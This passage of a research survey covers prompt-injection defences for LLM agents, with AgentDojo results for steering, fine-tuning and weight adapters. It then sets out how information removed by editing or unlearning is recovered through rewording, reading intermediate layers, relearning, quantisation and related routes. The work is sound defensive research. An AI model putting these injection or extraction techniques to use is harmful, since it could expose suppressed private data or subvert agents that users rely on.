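| AgentDojo attacks that succeed, out of 180 | 62 | 32 | 12 | 9 |
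| AutoDojo success rate | 67.3% | 30.5% | 17.5% | 16.0% |
| Changed-argument samples cracked by a search, out of 18 | 18 | 17 | 13 | 1 |
| Utility kept on AgentDojo | 100% | 88.7% | 90.6% | 90.4% |

All four AgentDojo counts are too low because the runs had a short limit on the model's output, which cut off some attacks before they could finish. The counts can still be used to compare methods. On this benchmark, steering did about as well as fine-tuning, with about the same loss of utility. The difference between 12 and 9 could easily be chance, and every attack that succeeded against either defence was a case of delegated authority.

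Fine-tuning had a clear lead only on changed arguments. Part of that lead may come from the test, since the search used kinds of wording that SecAlign was trained on. CachePrune was well behind on security and no better on utility. The whole comparison comes from CounterSteer's developer, so an independent one would be valuable, especially for CachePrune.

Filters that prioritise security can make an agent less useful. On gpt-oss, the PIGuard filter let only 1.1% of AgentDojo attacks through, but the agent kept just 58.2% of its utility because the filter also deleted harmless tool results.

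### Weight edits on injection benchmarks

Nobody seems to have published a test of a direct weight edit on AgentDojo or a similar benchmark. The closest evidence for such an edit is the experiment in which Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues put instructions to lie in retrieved documents. The results were mixed, and the experiment didn't involve tools or actions.

Trained weight changes have been more successful. *Weight-Level Defenses Improve LLM Agent Adversarial Robustness* introduces ALICE, a low-rank adapter trained on pairs of agent transcripts with and without an attack. When an injection is present, the adapter moves the activations of the model's output tokens back towards the user's task. On Llama 3.3 70B, it lowered the average success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 14.04% to 0.31%, while the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 43.9% to 41.7%. A developer can merge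 such an adapter into the weights permanently, with no steering code. Because ALICE acts on the model's output, it might also help against changed arguments, which CounterSteer misses.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) also reports that attacks on open reasoning models succeeded less often after this training, even though the attackers were trained specifically to beat each defended model.

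ALICE and SecAlign suggest that changing the weights alone can make a model treat sources differently, well enough to stop most of the attacks in these tests. Both needed gradient training on examples of attacks. It is unknown whether a small edit computed from a direction, like those used against toxicity or looping, could do the same. To find out, a developer would have to give the edited model the same instructions from the user and from a document, and measure how often it follows each.

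## Whether removed information can be recovered

A phone number may remain in an edited model's weights even if the model never writes it. Researchers have recovered supposedly removed information by rewording questions or adding context, reading the model's intermediate layers, training it further, and compressing its weights. These methods require different kinds of access and give different evidence about where the information was.

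### Rewording and added context

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used ROME and MEMIT to delete single facts from GPT-J, then tried to recover them. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was among 20 candidates, because an attacker can often check several guesses, for example by trying each password or emailing every address on a short list. In the main experiment, they used ROME to make the model give a meaningless reply instead of the answer. A second language model then reworded the questions, and the edited model's answers revealed 29% of the facts.

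The recovered facts were still in the weights, and the edit had not covered every wording that leads to them. Including rewordings in the edit helped only when the attacker used exactly the same ones. More aggressive edits did help, but lowered accuracy on similar facts by 27.8 points.

Trained unlearning has the same weakness. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, and found that simply rewording the prompt or adding five worked examples to it could raise accuracy on the unlearned material more than tenfold.

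Added context can also revive an old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama 3 8B to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as the US president. The model reverted to Biden when the prompt first asked whether Biden was president. They call this superficial editing. When the prompt began with a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, 72.5% of AlphaEdit's edits and 52.8% of MEMIT's reverted, although both methods had perfect efficacy on the standard test. When it began with a question instead, 34.5% of AlphaEdit's edits reverted.

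These rates probably overstate the problem. Xie and colleagues seem to have built their test set from prompts that had already made an edited model revert. Every added text also contains the old answer, so the model may be copying it instead of recalling it. Because the attacker has to supply the old answer, this attack can't reveal a phone number to someone who doesn't already have it.

The old answer seems to enter late in the computation. In the early layers, the added text weakened the new answer at the last token of the subject's name, but the old answer did not overtake it there. Certain attention heads in the upper layers then wrote the old answer at the last token of the prompt. Switching off the most prominent of these heads after a ROME edit lowered the old answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6%. The results of Geva and colleagues suggest that these heads may hold a second copy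 of the fact, which ROME doesn't change. But heads that copy names from the prompt would give the same result. Repeating the test with the name of someone who was never president would help distinguish the two explanations.

Edits to different facts may also share a weakness. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) presents MEMENTO, which learns a reusable prompt that restores original facts without changing the edited weights. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) looks for a small set of weights whose deletion would undo many edits at once.

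### Reading the intermediate layers

In their other attacks, Patil and colleagues used the unembedding to turn each layer's activations into token probabilities. A deleted answer often became likely in the middle layers and unlikely again before the last. By looking for tokens whose probability rose or fell sharply between layers, they recovered 38% of the facts when allowed 20 guesses and 18% when allowed one.

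Success by this route shows that the model still retrieves the answer but later computation outweighs it. This is consistent with Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. How much information remains depends heavily on what the edit trains the model to do. The table shows how often the deleted answer was among 20 candidates after ROME edits.

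| Aim of the edit | Reading the layers | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Give a meaningless reply | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| Make the true answer unlikely | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| Give a false answer | 99.8% | 20.1% |
| Spread probability evenly, at intermediate layers too | 2.4% | 27.9% |

Edits that insert a false answer, the kind used in most tests of ROME, left the true answer recoverable almost every time on one set of questions and 45.1% of the time on another. The last kind of edit stopped nearly all attacks on the model's layers but was no better against reworded questions. A developer who tested only one kind of attack could therefore wrongly conclude that the fact was gone.

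All the answers in these tests were single tokens. Someone with twenty guesses can sometimes find such an answer even if the model retains no trace of the fact, for example when the answer is a country's language. A phone number spans several tokens and is much harder to guess, so these rates don't directly apply to phone numbers.

### Training on other facts

If someone trains an edited model on the deleted facts themselves, the model may simply learn them again. Deeb and Roger avoided this by making Llama 3 8B unlearn about 785 facts, training it on 628 of them, and testing it on the other 157. They chose facts that give almost no information about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Their measure was

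recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after this training) / (accuracy of the original model after the same training)

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with each of three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which makes the text to be forgotten less likely while training normally on other text. The texts used for recovery didn't contain the missing answers, so the answers must still have been in the weights. Training on some of the facts seems to have undone a general tendency to withhold all of them.

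The recovery rate slightly overstates the result because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 64% on four-choice questions, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 56%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model has regained about 31 of the original's 39 points above chance, or 80%.

Results differed for facts that the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning. For invented people's birthdays, the recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Accuracy after those two methods was therefore also below 35%, at most slightly above the 31.2% reached by a model that had the same training but had never seen the birthdays. Tests that add facts by fine-tuning and then remove them may therefore overstate how thorough unlearning is.

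Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can find information known to be present. They trained birthdays into the lower half of a model's layers, then hid them by changing only the upper half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and training on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. But they warn that the test could miss facts that a method hides separately, in different parts of the model. This limitation matters for methods like ROME, which edit one fact at a time and which their experiments didn't cover.

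Newer tests mostly agree with Deeb and Roger's. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) trained unlearned Llama 3.2 models on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and recovered much of the rest. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), modest training raised a Llama 3.1 8B model's accuracy on hazardous topics by 27 points after unlearning with RMU and 30 points after Adaptive RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's split to test a method designed to resist such recovery, and reports that the method reduces it.

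Studies disagree about whether the new training text must be related to the forgotten material. Doshi and Stickland restored almost all of the lost performance with unrelated data. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few related samples restored the knowledge fully, but Wikipedia text did not. *BLUR* (2025) found that closely related text worked best and that meaningless filler text helped only slightly. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. This could explain some of the disagreement, since "unrelated" texts can differ a lot in structure.

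Ordinary fine-tuning can also undo knowledge edits. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) shows that edits can disappear even when the fine-tuning data never mentions the edited fact. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning only the edited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning the whole model. Losing an edit doesn't always bring back the old answer, but a developer who plans to both edit and fine-tune a model would be safer fine-tuning first.

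### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantise a model, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that quantisation alone can undo unlearning. After unlearning with methods that also protect ordinary abilities, models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% when their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

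With N bits, rounding replaces a weight w with

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 0.8, the step Δ is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 0.319 and 0.338, so most of the change remains. Unlearning methods usually change weights very little to protect the model's other abilities. *QUAIL* (2026) points out that if enough weights round to their old values, the compressed model is nearly the same as it would be without unlearning.

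Zhang and colleagues tested this with the Harry Potter novels. The table shows how closely each model's continuations match the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with protection for other text | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with protection for other text | 12.4 | 70.9 |
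| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At full precision, the two protected methods appear completely successful, because they score slightly below the model fine-tuned without the novels. Rounding the weights adds no text and involves no training, so any text it recovers must already have been in the weights. Gradient ascent alone withstood rounding only because it had destroyed the model.

Some methods avoid this failure. Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to fewer parts of the model, which kept the score for gradient ascent near 16 at both precisions. Using this approach with another method, however, cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a score of only 0.87 on the same novels at 4 bits, and *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery with its own method at 4 or 8 bits. These results don't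 show that the information is gone, because a larger change can also hide information without removing it.

Rounding the weights undid methods that spread small changes across many of them. A rank-one edit concentrates its change in one matrix, so rounding may affect it less.

### The control for fast learning

When a model regains a topic after further training, it may have just learned the topic quickly from the new data. Deeb and Roger's split rules out this explanation for independent facts, but it doesn't work for skills such as programming, where practice on some tasks helps with the rest. For skills, researchers need a control model that never saw the removed data and receives the same further training. If the edited model improves much faster than the control, its weights still held something useful about the topic.

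A test without this control can be misleading, as results from image classifiers show. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), models trained from scratch without one class of images had 0% accuracy on that class. One relearning attack raised this to about 66% on a dataset with 10 classes and 85% on a larger one. An evaluator who didn't know how these models were trained could have concluded that they had retained information about the class. The same caution applies to *BLADE* (2026), an unlearning method whose nearly perfect forgetting scores worsened after one pass of training on the forgotten data. A model that had never been trained on that data would also have learned some of it during that pass.

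Language models unlearned with RMU recover removed information faster than control models trained on filtered data. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an RMU model matched an ordinary model's performance on the removed topic within 50 training steps, while the control, whose data was strictly filtered, needed 350. The gap depends on how thorough the filter is. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models with 1.8 billion weights needed 1.5 times as many training tokens to catch up after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after individual tokens were removed. The gap between RMU and filtering grew with model size.

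In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and a control on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's output probabilities on both languages until their outputs nearly matched. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the control. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, was about as slow as the control. The models had nearly the same outputs before the Korean training, so the difference in speed must have come from what was left in the formerly bilingual model's weights.

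Slow relearning can be misleading too. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found that some models recovered little because unlearning had damaged them overall. *UNO* (2025), which studies image generators, compared several unlearned models with one retrained without the forgotten images. Every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one on a dataset of faces, but less on handwritten digits. The lower recovery suggests that unlearning made the digits harder to learn, rather than returning the models to the state they would have been in without that data.

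### Distilling into a fresh model

The third model's slow relearning suggested a way to make unlearning last. Distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". Lee and colleagues first used ordinary unlearning to suppress the unwanted ability in a teacher, then distilled the teacher into a student that started with random weights. The student kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted one far more slowly than the teacher. In some tests, it relearned the ability nearly as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

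This works because the student receives only the teacher's outputs, so knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights without affecting those outputs cannot reach the student. The teacher therefore has to suppress the ability well. In the arithmetic experiments, which aimed to remove multiplication and division, an RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of those problems, compared with 1.3% for a teacher trained to be maximally uncertain about them. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning.

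Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_teacher + αβN

N is random noise, α sets how much of the teacher to erase, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a teacher weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. Distillation then repairs the damage. Larger values of α gave more protection but needed more repair. At its strongest setting, this method, UNDO, was as resistant as retraining on filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

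Those results come from models with about 100 million weights. On Gemma 2 2B, UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous topics but lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they repaired this model too little, because they used only 0.015% as much data as its original training used.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can also keep the information out of the model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their strict filter removed the 8% to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. A more selective version passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

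The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens about the removed topic, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. They showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Training on Wikipedia text also didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles activations on hazardous text.

Filtering has to happen before training. The classifier takes little compute, but a developer who already has a model would have to train the whole model again to remove even one person's phone number. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could use the missing information when the prompt supplied it. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood further training together with a prompt that supplied the information.

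Some researchers argue that filtering training data works better for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, than for tendencies such as toxicity. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Filtering is therefore probably a poor fit for social bias and prompt injection too.

Distillation and filtering both produce weights that never encoded the information or, in UNDO's case, weights too damaged to preserve most of it. A local edit starts from weights that already encode the information, so the developer has to find every copy. *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes SGTM, which is meant to avoid that search by training a model to keep an unwanted topic in a reserved set of weights that the developer can later delete. The resulting model resisted relearning for 350 steps, as long as a strictly filtered model did, but was somewhat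 worse at general knowledge.

*DETER* (2026) actively suppresses a topic throughout pretraining. This more than doubled resistance to later training on the topic, compared with filtering alone or RMU. Models trained on filtered data never saw the topic, so missing information alone does not explain the greater resistance.

### Who can recover the information

A user with only chat access can reword questions, add context and collect many answers. For that user, the 29% from Patil and colleagues is more relevant than the recovery rates after training. The provider can make these attacks harder by limiting the number of attempts and filtering the output. If the provider lets customers fine-tune its models, they can also try to recover information through training, even if they never see the weights.

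Someone who has the weights can use all four routes, and can also compare the weights with an earlier version to see what the developer edited. The developer can't limit that person's attempts or withdraw copies already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 training steps isn't a large obstacle for a capable attacker. They expect good training data to be harder to get, noting that the hazardous-knowledge benchmark and its accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to make. But an attacker doesn't need training data to recover a private phone number if reading the layers or rounding the weights reveals it.

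Recovery can also happen by accident. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own documents may restore information the developer had suppressed. A provider that tests an edited model at full precision but serves a 4-bit version to save memory could expose the removed text to chat users.
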